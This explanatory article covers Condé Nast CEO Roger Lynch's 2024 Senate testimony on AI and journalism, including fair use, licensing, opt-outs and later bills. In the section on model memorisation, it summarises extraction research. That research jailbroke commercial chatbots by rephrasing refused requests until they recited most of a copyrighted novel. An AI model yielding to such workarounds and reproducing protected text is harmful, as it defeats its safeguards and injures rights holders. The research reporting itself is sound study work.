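# Roger Lynch's Senate testimony on AI and journalism, January 2024

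## The hearing and the copyright question behind it

On 10 January 2024 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on artificial intelligence and journalism. Its subject was generative AI, software that learns patterns from a large body of existing work, including journalism, and produces text, images or sound on request. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, told the senators that AI companies had built their tools with "stolen goods". He asked Congress to make the companies obtain licences, meaning the copyright owners' permission, usually for payment. The companies held that US copyright law already allowed the copying under a rule called fair use.

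The hearing took place before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the most senior senator from the minority party. The law firm Akin Gump's memorandum, *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), counts eleven senators who took part.

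The official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists four witnesses. Lynch spoke for Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, Vogue and Wired. Danielle Coffey ran the News/Media Alliance, a trade association. *Statement of Danielle Coffey* (2024) puts its membership at over 2,200 publishers, from the largest news and magazine companies to hyperlocal newspapers. Curtis LeGeyt headed the National Association of Broadcasters, whose members include thousands of local television and radio stations, according to *Statement of Curtis LeGeyt* (2024). Jeff Jarvis taught at the journalism school of the City University of New York. In *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024), he said he had been a journalist for fifty years and a journalism professor for eighteen.

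No AI company testified, so the senators heard the developers' legal position largely from people who rejected it. Three of the four witnesses led organisations that stood to collect licence fees for themselves or their members. Jarvis came closest to defending the developers' position, though he had his own reasons.

Lynch had spent much of his career buying rights to other people's work. He started Sling TV, which streams live television over the internet, and later ran the music service Pandora. His written testimony, printed in full in InPublishing's *Roger Lynch testifies*, presents both as successful businesses built on licensed content, and so as evidence that a technology company can pay for what it distributes. His own company, Condé Nast, was under strain. It had cut at least 300 jobs in 2023, about 5% of its workforce, according to *While New York Times litigates over AI, many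 media companies will liquidate* (Tobitt, 2024).

### Why the hearing came in January 2024

Two weeks earlier, on 27 December 2023, the New York Times had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its major investor and partner, in federal court in Manhattan. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) accuses them of copying millions of Times articles to build products that compete with the newspaper, and of giving Times material particular emphasis. The Times had tried for months to negotiate payment before suing. It sought billions of dollars in damages.

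On 8 January, two days before the hearing, OpenAI (2024) called the suit "without merit" in a post on its website. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, OpenAI said in the post that it worked with news organisations and that training a model on copyrighted text was fair use. It said it still offered publishers an opt-out "because it's the right thing to do", letting them tell its crawler not to take their pages. OpenAI described ChatGPT's word-for-word repetition of articles, which it called "regurgitation", as a rare bug that it was working to remove.

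By then some publishers had chosen to sell OpenAI access to their work. In July 2023 the Associated Press, the American news agency, agreed to license part of its text archive to OpenAI and received access to the company's technology and expertise in return. Neither side disclosed the price, the agency reported in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI signs deal with AP to license news stories* (2023). OpenAI had also signed an agreement with Axel Springer, the German media group. Under that agreement, Time reported, ChatGPT would summarise articles from the group's outlets, with links and attribution.

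Publishers could point to these contracts as proof that a market for licences existed and that OpenAI was able to use it. The contracts are weaker evidence of what the law required, because a company may pay for convenient access to a clean archive, or to avoid a lawsuit, while believing that it needs no permission. Outsiders also could not tell what OpenAI thought the articles were worth, because the price of the Associated Press deal was secret and part of the payment was in technology.

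The Times was a prominent plaintiff, but others had sued AI companies before it. Time lists a suit that three visual artists brought against the makers of image generators in January 2023, and another that the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors brought against OpenAI and Meta that July. A judge dismissed parts of the artists' case in October, and they filed an amended version the next month. In his testimony, Lynch counted more than twenty pending suits against generative AI companies.

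### How a model uses an article

The word "use" covers several different acts in this dispute, and a court may treat them differently.

The first act is training, the stage at which a developer adjusts a model on copied works. The developer gathers text with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, or takes a ready-made archive of the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the original. It repeats this across the whole collection, typically trillions of tokens.

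After training, the developer keeps the set of numbers, which contains no readable file of a New Yorker article. The model can still reproduce some passages closely or word for word, often because they occurred many times in the training text. Researchers call this memorisation. For copyright purposes, though, the developer has already copied each article in full when gathering the text, before anyone uses the model.

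Output is what the model gives the user. It may be new text, a paraphrase of an article, or a copy of one. A publisher could object to the use of its articles in training even if the model never repeated a sentence from them. If an article appears verbatim in the output, the publisher has a second and more familiar complaint, because anyone can compare the two texts.

Training also has an end date, so a model's training data can't include a story that broke this morning. Developers work around this with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a user asks a question, the system first searches for relevant documents, often on the live web, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. An article can therefore reach a chatbot's user even if no one trained a model on it.

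An ordinary search engine also copies pages to index them, but it shows a snippet and a link, and the reader has to visit the publisher's site for the rest. A RAG system can give a complete answer. Coffey named Microsoft's Bing and the start-up Perplexity at the hearing as chatbots that search the web and can summarise articles in this way, according to The Decoder's *AI in journalism*. Lynch (2024) remarked in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to questions Hawley sent him after the hearing, that a consumer can hardly tell which words a model generated and which a system copied from the internet.

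In its complaint, the Times objects separately to the copying used to build the models and to output that recites its articles, closely summarises them or mimics their style. It also objects to answers drawn from Bing's search index, which it says contain excerpts and summaries much longer than a traditional search engine would show.

### Fair use

Copyright gives an author or publisher the exclusive right to copy a work, with exceptions. Fair use is the broadest exception in US law. Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 mentions criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as typical purposes, and then tells courts to consider four factors:

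1. The purpose and character of the use. Why did someone copy the work, and was it for commercial gain or for something like non-profit teaching?
2. The nature of the copied work. Courts guard fiction and other imaginative work more closely than factual writing. A news report sits towards the factual end, and copyright covers its wording but never the facts in it.
3. The amount copied, in proportion to the whole work, and how important that part was. Training normally takes entire articles.
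4. The effect of the copying on the market for the work or on its value. Lawyers often shorten this to market harm.

The statute has no formula for combining these factors. Judges weigh them together case by case, so neither a commercial motive nor the copying of a whole work is decisive on its own. Both sides could therefore say with some confidence in January 2024 that the law already favoured them.

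Much of the argument concerns the word "transformative", which does not appear in section 107. A use is transformative if it gives the copied material a new purpose or character, and this counts in its favor under the first factor. The Supreme Court adopted the term in 1994, in a case about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". Even copying entire books can qualify. Google copied millions of books in full so that people could search them and see short extracts, and in 2015 the federal appeals court that covers New York found this fair because a search tool serves a different purpose from a book and does not replace it.

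In May 2023, however, the Supreme Court held that a new look or meaning does not by itself make copying fair when the copy serves much the same commercial purpose as the original. The case concerned a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph and that his foundation later licensed to Condé Nast.

OpenAI argued that training uses published work for a new purpose. In a November 2023 filing to the US Copyright Office, quoted in Weiss's *No excuse for AI to pilfer news content, media tells Senate*, it said training was "squarely in line with established precedents" on transformative uses by technology companies. On this view, a developer copies an article to extract patterns of language, a different purpose from a reader's.

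The Times argued in its complaint that there is nothing transformative about using its work to make products that take its audience. OpenAI asked for training to be judged separately from the chatbot's output, and it treated word-for-word copying in that output as a fault to fix. The Times judged training by the product it led to, reasoning that if the chatbot's answers compete with the articles, then copying the articles to build the chatbot had a competing purpose from the start.

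### The senators' opening positions

Blumenthal opened by saying that the rise of big technology companies was "directly responsible" for the decline of local news, and that Meta, Google and OpenAI were now training models on the work of newspapers and authors without credit or payment, as Time reported. Those models then competed with the papers for readers and revenue. According to Akin Gump, he also described newspapers closing, hedge funds buying papers for their real estate, and places left with no paper, particularly rural areas and communities of color. He cited the New York Times lawsuit and wanted Congress to move faster than it had on social media.

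Lynch's history combined the news industry's earlier decline with the threat from generative AI. Northwestern University researchers, cited by Time, found that nearly a third of American newspapers and almost two-thirds of newspaper journalists' jobs had disappeared since 2005. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In Roll Call's *AI chatbots should pay for news, bipartisan Senate group says* (2024), Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies AI and journalism at Northwestern, attributed the layoffs to huge changes in the media's business model and to competition for attention. The figures explain why publishers feared losing more readers, but they cannot show that generative AI had caused such a loss.

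Blumenthal floated several measures:

- licensing for the journalism that AI companies use;
- a framework to make the companies disclose more, including about their use of copyrighted work;
- a clarification that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for users' posts, does not cover AI;
- changes to antitrust law aimed at the large platforms' advertising business.

In *The future of journalism*, an account for a publishers' trade body, Santoni Vicens (2024) also lists incentives for companies to develop trustworthy products among Blumenthal's proposals. She records his maxim that rights need remedies, which explains why he wanted legislation even though most people in the room thought that copyright law already applied to AI. Part of his list had already appeared in an outline for AI legislation that he and Hawley published in September 2023. He said the outline's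 licence requirements would bring newspapers and broadcasters payment and public credit.

Hawley was less concerned with newspapers themselves. In Akin Gump's paraphrase, he contrasted the enthusiasm for AI among lobbyists and inside the Capitol with the worry he met in Missouri, and he warned that a few companies were coming to monopolise information and data. He asked how "normal people", including bloggers and working mothers as well as journalists, could protect their work and information, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images* (2024). That is a wider demand than Lynch's, since a licensing rule for publishers would do little for a parent whose family photographs ended up in a training set.

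Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat whose father had been a journalist, also made an opening statement. She described what local papers do for a town, from disaster alerts to sports reports. She contrasted newspapers' falling advertising revenue with Google's billions and expected generative AI to make things worse. She also wanted a ban on deepfake political advertisements and worried about faked images of news anchors. To help newspapers financially, she backed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill she led with the Republican John Kennedy to let publishers bargain jointly with the large platforms. She said that negotiations in Australia and Canada had brought money to local news. Australia passed its law in 2021 and Canada in June 2023. Both laws concern payment for news that platforms carry or link to, and neither settles whether a developer needs permission to train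 a model on news.

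## What Lynch told the senators

Lynch began by arguing, in the statement that InPublishing reprinted, that AI companies had built their tools with "stolen goods". He wrote that they copied and displayed publishers' work without permission or payment and then competed with the publishers. MediaPost's *Conde Nast CEO Lynch Urges Congress To Act On GenAI* quotes him using the same words at the hearing. The Decoder's *Journalism professor Jeff Jarvis says we need to rethink copyright* credits the phrase to Coffey, but it does not appear in her written statement, where she complains of copying "without authorization and without consent".

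The phrase "stolen goods" is legally imprecise. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that bootleg Elvis Presley records were not "stolen" goods under a federal criminal statute, because a copyright infringer does not take the owner's property away. The phrase also assumes that the copying was unlawful, when the dispute is over whether it was fair use, which does not infringe copyright.

Lynch rejected the AI companies' argument that a model learns from an article much as a person does, and that nobody needs a licence to read and learn. He called this a false analogy. He said chatbots often displayed text plainly derived from the works they had taken in, and described the process as "mashing up copies at enormous scale and speed". He added that copyright law would not let a person do this either.

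That argument is strongest against a model's output. It would not apply to a model that never repeated a sentence from the magazine, even if its developer had copied every issue. On training itself, Lynch argued more simply that AI companies pay for engineers and computer time, and should also pay for content as another raw material.

He then described how the tools hurt publishers' business. He called a traditional search result a "teaser" for the article, whereas a chatbot answered in full and invited follow-up questions, so the reader had no reason to leave. The publisher lost the page view and the chance to show advertisements, sell a subscription, earn a commission on a purchase or learn what its readers wanted. Those revenues paid for reporters, travel, security and fact-checkers. If they shrank, Lynch argued, publishers would produce less journalism, and AI search would eventually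 have little to search except poor material and misinformation.

Lynch's figures described the market before AI, and he had none for the traffic that AI had already taken. Google, Amazon and Meta received over 60% of digital advertising revenue. An economic study he cited estimated that Facebook and Google Search would owe American news publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year under the proposed Journalism Competition and Preservation Act. In his answers to Hawley, Lynch said that when Facebook gave news less prominence in 2023, some publishers reportedly lost more than 80% of the visits it had sent them. These figures support the forecast that a platform could quickly cut publishers' income by changing its product, because publishers already depended on a few platforms.

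Lynch also worried about accuracy, because chatbots invented statements and sometimes attributed them to real publications, which damaged those publications' reputations. He feared that readers faced with many convincing fakes would stop trusting any source. His staff already had to spend time checking that images and other material were not AI fakes.

Lynch argued that leaving the matter to the courts would take too long and cost too much. He wrote that AI companies were counting on the "expense, delay, and uncertainty" of litigation to avoid negotiating, and that some had told Condé Nast directly that they should have its content for free. When Blumenthal asked about smaller publishers, Lynch described a case going through trial and appeals, perhaps up to the Supreme Court. In the exchange, which Tobitt quotes, he said "many, many" media companies would go out of business before it ended.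 Publishers that did negotiate faced companies that could reduce their traffic at will, and Lynch told Hawley that Condé Nast always worried about retaliation if talks failed.

### What he asked Congress to do

Lynch made four requests in his written statement:

- Congress should clarify that fair use does not cover commercial generative AI, so that AI companies need a licence for the copyrighted work they use. He wanted this to cover both training and output.
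- AI providers should have to disclose when a system has produced output without human review.
- They should make sure that their systems do not attribute to Condé Nast's brands material that the company did not create.
- The Senate should confirm an Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, the White House official who advises the administration on enforcing copyrights, patents and trademarks.

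The licence rule was by far the most important. The disclosure rule would have put a notice on almost every chatbot answer, since people rarely check answers before users see them. The attribution rule would have required attribution that developers could improve but not guarantee, because a model can generate a plausible sentence and a plausible source for it even if the two never appeared together in its training data.

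The coordinator's post had been vacant since 2021, and Lynch said that an "excellent bipartisan candidate" was ready. He did not name her, but he evidently meant Deborah Robinson, head of intellectual property enforcement at the film and television company Paramount Global. President Biden had chosen her in May 2023, according to IPWatchdog (2023). She was still only the nominee when she became a senior vice president at the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition in August 2024, according to IACC (2024). GAO's *Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator*, a federal vacancy record, lists two nominations for her. One was rejected, withdrawn or returned, and no action was taken on the other.

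In July 2025 the office still had no head. In a letter opposing a proposed cut to the office's budget, ACEF (2025) said the office had been a "missing link" since the last coordinator left and asked for a new coordinator by the end of the year. The U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)* listed no nominee for the post in mid-November 2026. The list omits people the Senate has already confirmed, so someone could have been appointed between those dates.

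### Private bargaining, with music as the model

Lynch wanted AI companies to be required to ask publishers for permission. If Congress clarified that they needed licences, he said, "the free market will take care of the rest". He did not want Congress to set a price. The Decoder described his position as "mandatory licensing", which is easy to misread as a compulsory licence, under which a publisher could not refuse and a public body might fix the fee.

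The developers' practical objection was that no company could negotiate with the owners of millions of works. Lynch replied that music had solved this through collective licensing. In the United States, songwriters and music publishers let organisations such as ASCAP and BMI license public performances of their songs. When a radio station buys a licence from one of these organisations, it covers the organisation's whole catalogue, and the organisation divides the money among its members. Lynch also named the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses published text, and the image libraries Shutterstock and Getty Images. He told Hawley, in Akin Gump's paraphrase, that such organisations made licensing simpler for all producers of content, including small ones.

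He called these "private market solutions", but the government regulates music licensing. ASCAP and BMI have operated since 1941 under antitrust settlements with the Justice Department. They must license any station or service that applies, and if the two sides cannot agree on a fee, a federal judge sets it. US law also has a compulsory licence for making copies of songs that have already been released, and another for internet radio. Pandora, which Lynch had run, built its original service on the internet radio licence, so it could play a recording without asking the record label. Music licensing shows that a technology company can pay very large numbers of owners. It is weaker support for his claim that Congress need only declare a right and step back, because the government also limits music owners' power to refuse and sometimes sets the price.

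Lynch also said that technology companies had already licensed music and television for their streaming services. He told Hawley that they were willing to buy content when a clear framework obliged them to. He cited Australia's payment law as a sign that new money would go into hiring journalists.

### "Already the law"

Lynch described paid licensing as "good policy, good business and already the law", but he also asked Congress to "eliminate any doubt" that AI companies needed licences. That request raises the question of why he needed a new statute if the law was already clear.

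The two positions can be consistent, because a person may be sure of winning a lawsuit and still be unable to afford ten years of it. A short statute would have settled the main defence, fair use, at once for everyone, including publishers too small to sue. It would also have changed the negotiations, because a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to offer much. Lynch said that developers' opening position was that they owed nothing. Hawley also warned that if the companies' reading of fair use prevailed, it would be "the exception that swallows the rule", according to Complete Music Update's *US Congress told to clarify AI training is not fair use* (2024).

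Lynch wanted Congress to replace the courts' case-by-case weighing of fair use with a single answer for commercial generative AI, which is a bigger change than his word "clarify" suggests. He wrote that copying is clearly not fair when it harms the market for a work, but market harm is only one of the four fair use factors, and courts had not yet decided how it applied to AI training.

The choice of word also mattered for existing models. US courts usually presume that a new statute does not govern past conduct, but they are more willing to apply one to earlier events if it only states what the law had meant all along. Most of the copying Lynch complained about had already happened, so a clarification would help him more than a change. Asking for one was also risky, because if Congress declined, developers could cite the request as a sign that publishers themselves had doubts.

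### Do models keep "complete copies"?

In his written statement, Lynch said that AI tools "maintain complete copies of the works they train on". When he answered Hawley's questions after the hearing, he repeated the sentence almost word for word but wrote "copies" instead of "complete copies", without explaining the change. He also granted that models "encode in new and unique ways".

As a general description of a model, the original claim cannot be right, and simple arithmetic shows why. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The version with 70 billion adjustable numbers takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is more than 400 times less. No known method can compress ordinary text that far and still recover all of it. (A developer may well keep complete copies in its training archive, but the archive is separate from the model.)

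A model can nevertheless hold some works almost entirely. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They used models that anyone can download, so they could read the probability the model assigned to every token. They cut each book into passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. With Llama 3.1 70B, the chance was better than even for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for an older Llama model of similar size. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%. A model that had learned only general patterns of English would have almost no chance of producing 50 specified tokens in a row, so the wording must be in the model in some form.

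Companies that sell chatbots try to stop them from reciting. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested those defences in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each chatbot the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Where a model refused, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked, a technique called jailbreaking. They then measured how much of the book had come out in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter book the results were:

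| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Yes | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure measures what the researchers could extract, which may be less than what the model had memorised. Newer models have since replaced all four.

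These experiments support Lynch's later wording much better than his first. Some models contained nearly complete copies of a few very famous books but little retrievable text from other books. Both teams tested books, so the rates do not apply to magazine articles. A model is more likely to memorise an article that many websites have reposted than one that appeared once behind a paywall.

Hawley asked whether any AI system had regurgitated Condé Nast's content. Lynch answered that the company had many examples from several brands, some word for word and others slightly paraphrased. He gave no titles, prompts or model names, so an outsider could not tell whether a passage came from the model's training data or from a web page the system had just fetched.

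### Could publishers opt out?

One of Lynch's two complaints about opt-outs was that they came too late. The companies had already trained their models, so a publisher that blocked them now could not withdraw its old articles. He said the only effect would be "to prevent a new competitor from training new models", a remark Weiss also reported. That is a little too strong, since an opt-out can also keep future articles out of the existing companies' next models. But he was right that opt-outs favor the companies that copied first.

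Lynch also complained about AI answers in search. He told the senators that a publisher that wanted to stay out of Google's or Bing's AI answers would have to leave "all of their search". Most digital publishers received half or more of their traffic from search engines, so this was no real choice. Coffey made a similar point in her written statement, comparing the arrangement to tying, the antitrust term for making customers accept one product to get another. Tobitt disputed Lynch's account in Press Gazette, noting that Google and Bing had both explained how publishers could opt out without disappearing from search results.

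The disagreement comes largely from confusing different controls. The crawler Googlebot collects pages for Google Search, and a site that blocks it will largely lose its place in the results. In September 2023 Google introduced a separate setting, Google-Extended, which publishers can add to robots.txt, the file where sites state what crawlers may take. It does not fetch pages itself, though people often call it Google's AI crawler. Publishers use it to tell Google not to train its Gemini models on pages its ordinary crawlers have collected, or use those pages to supply Gemini's answers outside Search.

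In his answers to Hawley, Lynch wrote that Condé Nast already excluded the Google bot associated with AI training from all its sites, though he believed Google had taken large amounts of its content before offering a way to opt out. The company let Google's search crawler through its paywalls so that readers could find its articles. Google's AI answers drew on the search index, so he warned that they could show users paywalled material even though Condé Nast had refused training.

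Lynch was close to right about Google but wrong about Bing. Google-Extended did not apply to the AI answers in Search, which Google was then testing as the Search Generative Experience and later renamed AI Overviews. A publisher could use a "nosnippet" tag to keep its text out of those answers, but the tag also removed the preview text from its ordinary search results, and fewer people click on a headline without a preview. For Bing, Microsoft had announced a tag in September 2023 that kept a page out of the chat answers but left it in the search results.

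Later evidence strengthened his complaint about Google. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's antitrust case that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose publishers had opted out of AI training. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. Google responded that it was still exploring a way for sites to opt out of the AI features in Search specifically. Lynch had complained two years earlier that publishers lacked this control.

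### The Bright Data comparison

Lynch also argued that technology companies objected to scraping when it happened to them. Meta and X, formerly Twitter, were both suing Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects data from websites and sells it. Reddit, he added, had made clear that it expected payment from companies that trained models on its users' posts. (Advance, the parent company of Condé Nast, was a major shareholder in Reddit.)

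On 23 January 2024, less than two weeks after the hearing, a federal judge in California ruled in Meta's suit that the company's terms of service did not stop Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out of Facebook and Instagram. Meta dropped the case the next month. In May another judge in the same court dismissed X's complaint. He reasoned in part that X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users, and that federal copyright law did not allow a website to create its own private copyright system. He later let X pursue a narrower claim about the strain on its servers.

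The comparison works well as a charge of double standards, especially against Meta, which was then defending its own use of authors' books. It is less useful as a guide to Lynch's legal position. Meta and X relied mainly on their terms of service because they did not own their users' posts. Condé Nast could claim copyright in much of its magazines' work, so the platforms' defeats did not show that it would lose. They did suggest that a publisher could not rely on its website's terms to stop copying that a court found copyright law permitted.

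## Where the other witnesses agreed and disagreed with him

Coffey and LeGeyt shared Lynch's main complaint, that AI companies had copied their members' work without asking or paying, but neither pressed Congress as hard as he did. Jarvis rejected that complaint, at least as it applied to training. In *Why can’t we be more like Norway?*, Jarvis (2024) called himself the "odd man out" and wrote that witnesses had little chance to argue with each other because they spoke only when a senator questioned them. Much of the disagreement therefore appears only in what they wrote.

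### Coffey: AI answers as competitors

Coffey argued that publishers had plenty of readers but too little money. In her written statement, she reported that news revenue had fallen 56% since 2014 while traffic to the top 46 news sites had risen 43%. She blamed the large platforms, which kept readers on their own pages and took up to 70% of what advertisers paid. Her comparison of revenue and traffic is loose, since the biggest sites can gain readers while local papers lose print advertising. But it explains why she saw generative AI as more of the same problem. She wrote that its answers served the same audience and purpose as the articles they drew on.

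In her written answers to Hawley, Coffey cited a study in which almost 65% of Google searches in 2020 ended without a click to another website. The study predates ChatGPT and covers every kind of search, including those for the weather or a phone number, so it can't show how many readers news sites have lost to AI.

She emphasized disclosure more than Lynch did. A publisher can't enforce its rights without knowing who copied its articles, so she wanted developers to keep and disclose records of the protected material they had trained on without permission. When Blumenthal suggested a searchable database, she agreed that it would help. Her position on licensing was close to Lynch's. She preferred voluntary deals, including collective ones, to terms set by the government.

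She also asked for a rule that was not among Lynch's four requests, to stop developers from making search ranking or advertising services depend on a publisher's consent to AI training. Without it, a right to refuse might give publishers little protection against Google, which could require a free licence as a condition of appearing in its search results.

### LeGeyt: copied stories and faked presenters

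LeGeyt gave the senators examples of AI products using local stations' news. KFVS-TV, in Hawley's home state of Missouri, had recently noticed its stories and graphics appearing on an AI-powered news app, often with no mention of the station. When someone asked a well-known generative AI system for the latest news in Parkersburg, West Virginia, it produced stories copied almost word for word from WTAP-TV's website, LeGeyt wrote. A station in Southern California found an AI tool answering questions with the station's headlines and stories, without credit or a link.

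All three cases concern what the AI systems produced. In the WTAP case, the request for the latest news almost certainly led the system to search the live web, so the case is good evidence of copying through retrieval but weak evidence about training. LeGeyt did not name the products or reproduce the answers, so his examples are hard to check.

He also worried about fakes. Someone had altered a clip of two television anchors chatting so that they appeared to deliver a racist, antisemitic rant, and the station had to sue the platform to get it taken down. Fraudsters had repeatedly used the face and voice of Jorge Ramos, a Univision presenter, to sell dubious financial services and sexual enhancement products. A licensing rule would not stop such fakes. Copyright may help a station when someone alters its footage, but it does not cover a presenter's face or voice.

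LeGeyt therefore welcomed the draft NO FAKES Act, a separate proposal on digital imitations of people, as long as it respected free speech. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the White House was still recommending in March 2026 that Congress protect people's voices and likenesses.

### Jarvis: a right to read and learn

Jarvis once ran the online arm of Advance, Condé Nast's parent company. He asked whether AI should have the same right as journalists to read, learn and use what they learn. He argued that reporters constantly take facts from one another's work and that news could not function otherwise.

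He supported this with history. The first US copyright act, in 1790, covered maps, charts and books but not newspapers, which were added in 1909. From 1792 the Post Office carried newspapers between editors for free so that they could reprint each other's articles. When radio arrived, publishers accused broadcasters of stealing their content. By threatening not to print programme listings, they forced broadcasters to accept the Biltmore Agreement of 1933. It limited radio to two news updates a day, without advertising, and made commentators wait twelve hours before discussing an event.

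The history shows that American newspapers did not always have strong copyright protection. The comparison with radio is weaker, because an announcer who retold a newspaper's story took its facts, which copyright does not protect, whereas a developer copies the article itself. Jarvis later conceded that a machine does not read, learn or have rights. He wrote that he had spoken metaphorically and meant that the law should not give AI developers fewer rights than the media have.

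Jarvis also feared for the open web. He was disturbed that the New York Times had demanded that Common Crawl remove the newspaper's articles from its archive. Common Crawl is a foundation that archives web pages and gives researchers free access to them. It had collected 250 billion pages, and its archive had contributed to 10,000 research papers. Jarvis warned that if reliable news moved behind paywalls, people and machines would be left with propaganda, spam and lies. Lynch also predicted a web full of poor material, but he thought unpaid copying would cause it. Both could be right, because a publisher that loses advertising revenue has more reason to put up a paywall.

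Jarvis also objected that compulsory payment would protect the largest AI companies. Google can afford licences that a small open-source project may have no income to pay for. Lynch proposed collective licensing to deal with the problem of scale. This makes it easier to find and pay the owners, but developers would still need the money for licences.

As an alternative, Jarvis pointed to Norway, where the media group Schibsted had asked other companies to contribute their work to a Norwegian-language model. A national organisation made a blanket deal for the research phase, and individual companies could opt out. The participants put off deciding how to divide any profits.

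### Training and output

After the hearing, Jarvis wrote that Lynch had "cleverly conflated training and output". Jarvis thought that teaching a model how words such as "White" and "House" relate was fair and transformative. He was more open to discussing terms for products that quote paywalled material in their answers.

Lynch recognised the difference between training and output, since he explicitly asked for a licence rule covering both. Jarvis's criticism applies more to his reasoning than to his request. Lynch's strongest evidence of harm concerns output, because it describes readers who get a full answer from an AI system and never visit the magazine. That evidence supports payment for training only if one judges training by what it produces, as the Times did. Coffey made that link openly when she objected to copying that served to "train and fuel" systems whose output replaced the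 original.

Public Knowledge's *Oversight of AI* (2024), a letter from an advocacy group to the subcommittee, took a position close to Jarvis's. The group expected courts to rule that training was fair use and thought existing copyright law could handle any infringing output.

If AI companies need a licence only for output, and not for training, a station such as WTAP can charge when a chatbot repeats that morning's story, but a magazine whose archive improved a model's prose gets nothing unless the model reproduces the magazine's text. Condé Nast owns The New Yorker and its long archive, so it had good reason to want payment for both training and output.

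### Whether publishers needed a new law

Lynch wanted Congress to act immediately. LeGeyt called talk of legislation "premature", according to TIME's *Experts Warn Congress of Dangers AI Poses to Journalism* (2024). He said the market could handle the rest if it was clear that current law applied to generative AI. In Akin Gump's paraphrase, Coffey told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that existing law adequately protected publishers, though there was room for Congress to act.

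Their positions were closer than the word "premature" implies. All three believed that the law already required a licence, and they disagreed mainly about how long to wait for the courts. LeGeyt also told Blumenthal that Congress should clarify the need for licences, and said it might have to intervene if AI companies still did not buy them.

Jarvis and Public Knowledge objected to the substance of Lynch's proposal. Journalists rely on fair use when they quote documents and criticise other people's work, and a statute that narrowed it for AI companies might narrow it for journalists too. That risk depends heavily on how the statute is drafted. Lynch asked for a rule limited to commercial generative AI, which need not affect a reporter quoting a leaked memo, though it could affect a newsroom that built its own AI tool.

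Lynch's warning about delay has held up well. Copyright owners have filed more than 150 suits against AI companies in the United States, according to a survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). In late November 2026, Giella still described the fair use question as unsettled. The Copyright Office nevertheless took a view similar to LeGeyt's in 2025, when it recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for the time being.

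### What Congress has done since

Congress has not passed the rule Lynch asked for. The closest bill is the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who had led the hearing, introduced on 21 July 2025. It would bar companies from using copyrighted works in AI training or AI-generated content without permission, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025). People could sue over the use of their works or personal data without clear consent, bring class actions, and seek court orders as well as money. The bill would also void earlier agreements that sent such disputes to private arbitration, according to the data site Quiver Quantitative, and states could add stronger protections.

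The bill goes well beyond Lynch's request, because it creates a new right to sue and covers personal data. It would come closer to helping Hawley's bloggers and working mothers. But Hawley's office says the right to sue belongs to individuals, so its value to a company such as Condé Nast is less clear. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and Quiver Quantitative listed no further action by June 2026. The Congressional Research Service still listed it as pending in November.

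Other proposals took up different parts of what the witnesses had wanted:

| Proposal | What it would do | Closest request in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| COPIED Media Act | Make developers liable for training on some copyrighted material | Lynch's licence rule |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (draft) | Make developers liable for training on copyrighted material | Lynch's licence rule |
| TRAIN Act | Let copyright owners subpoena training records | Coffey's disclosure rule |
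| CLEAR Act | Require developers to disclose the copyrighted works they trained on to the Copyright Office | Coffey's disclosure rule |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Require crawlers to state their identity and purpose | Coffey's controls on scraping |

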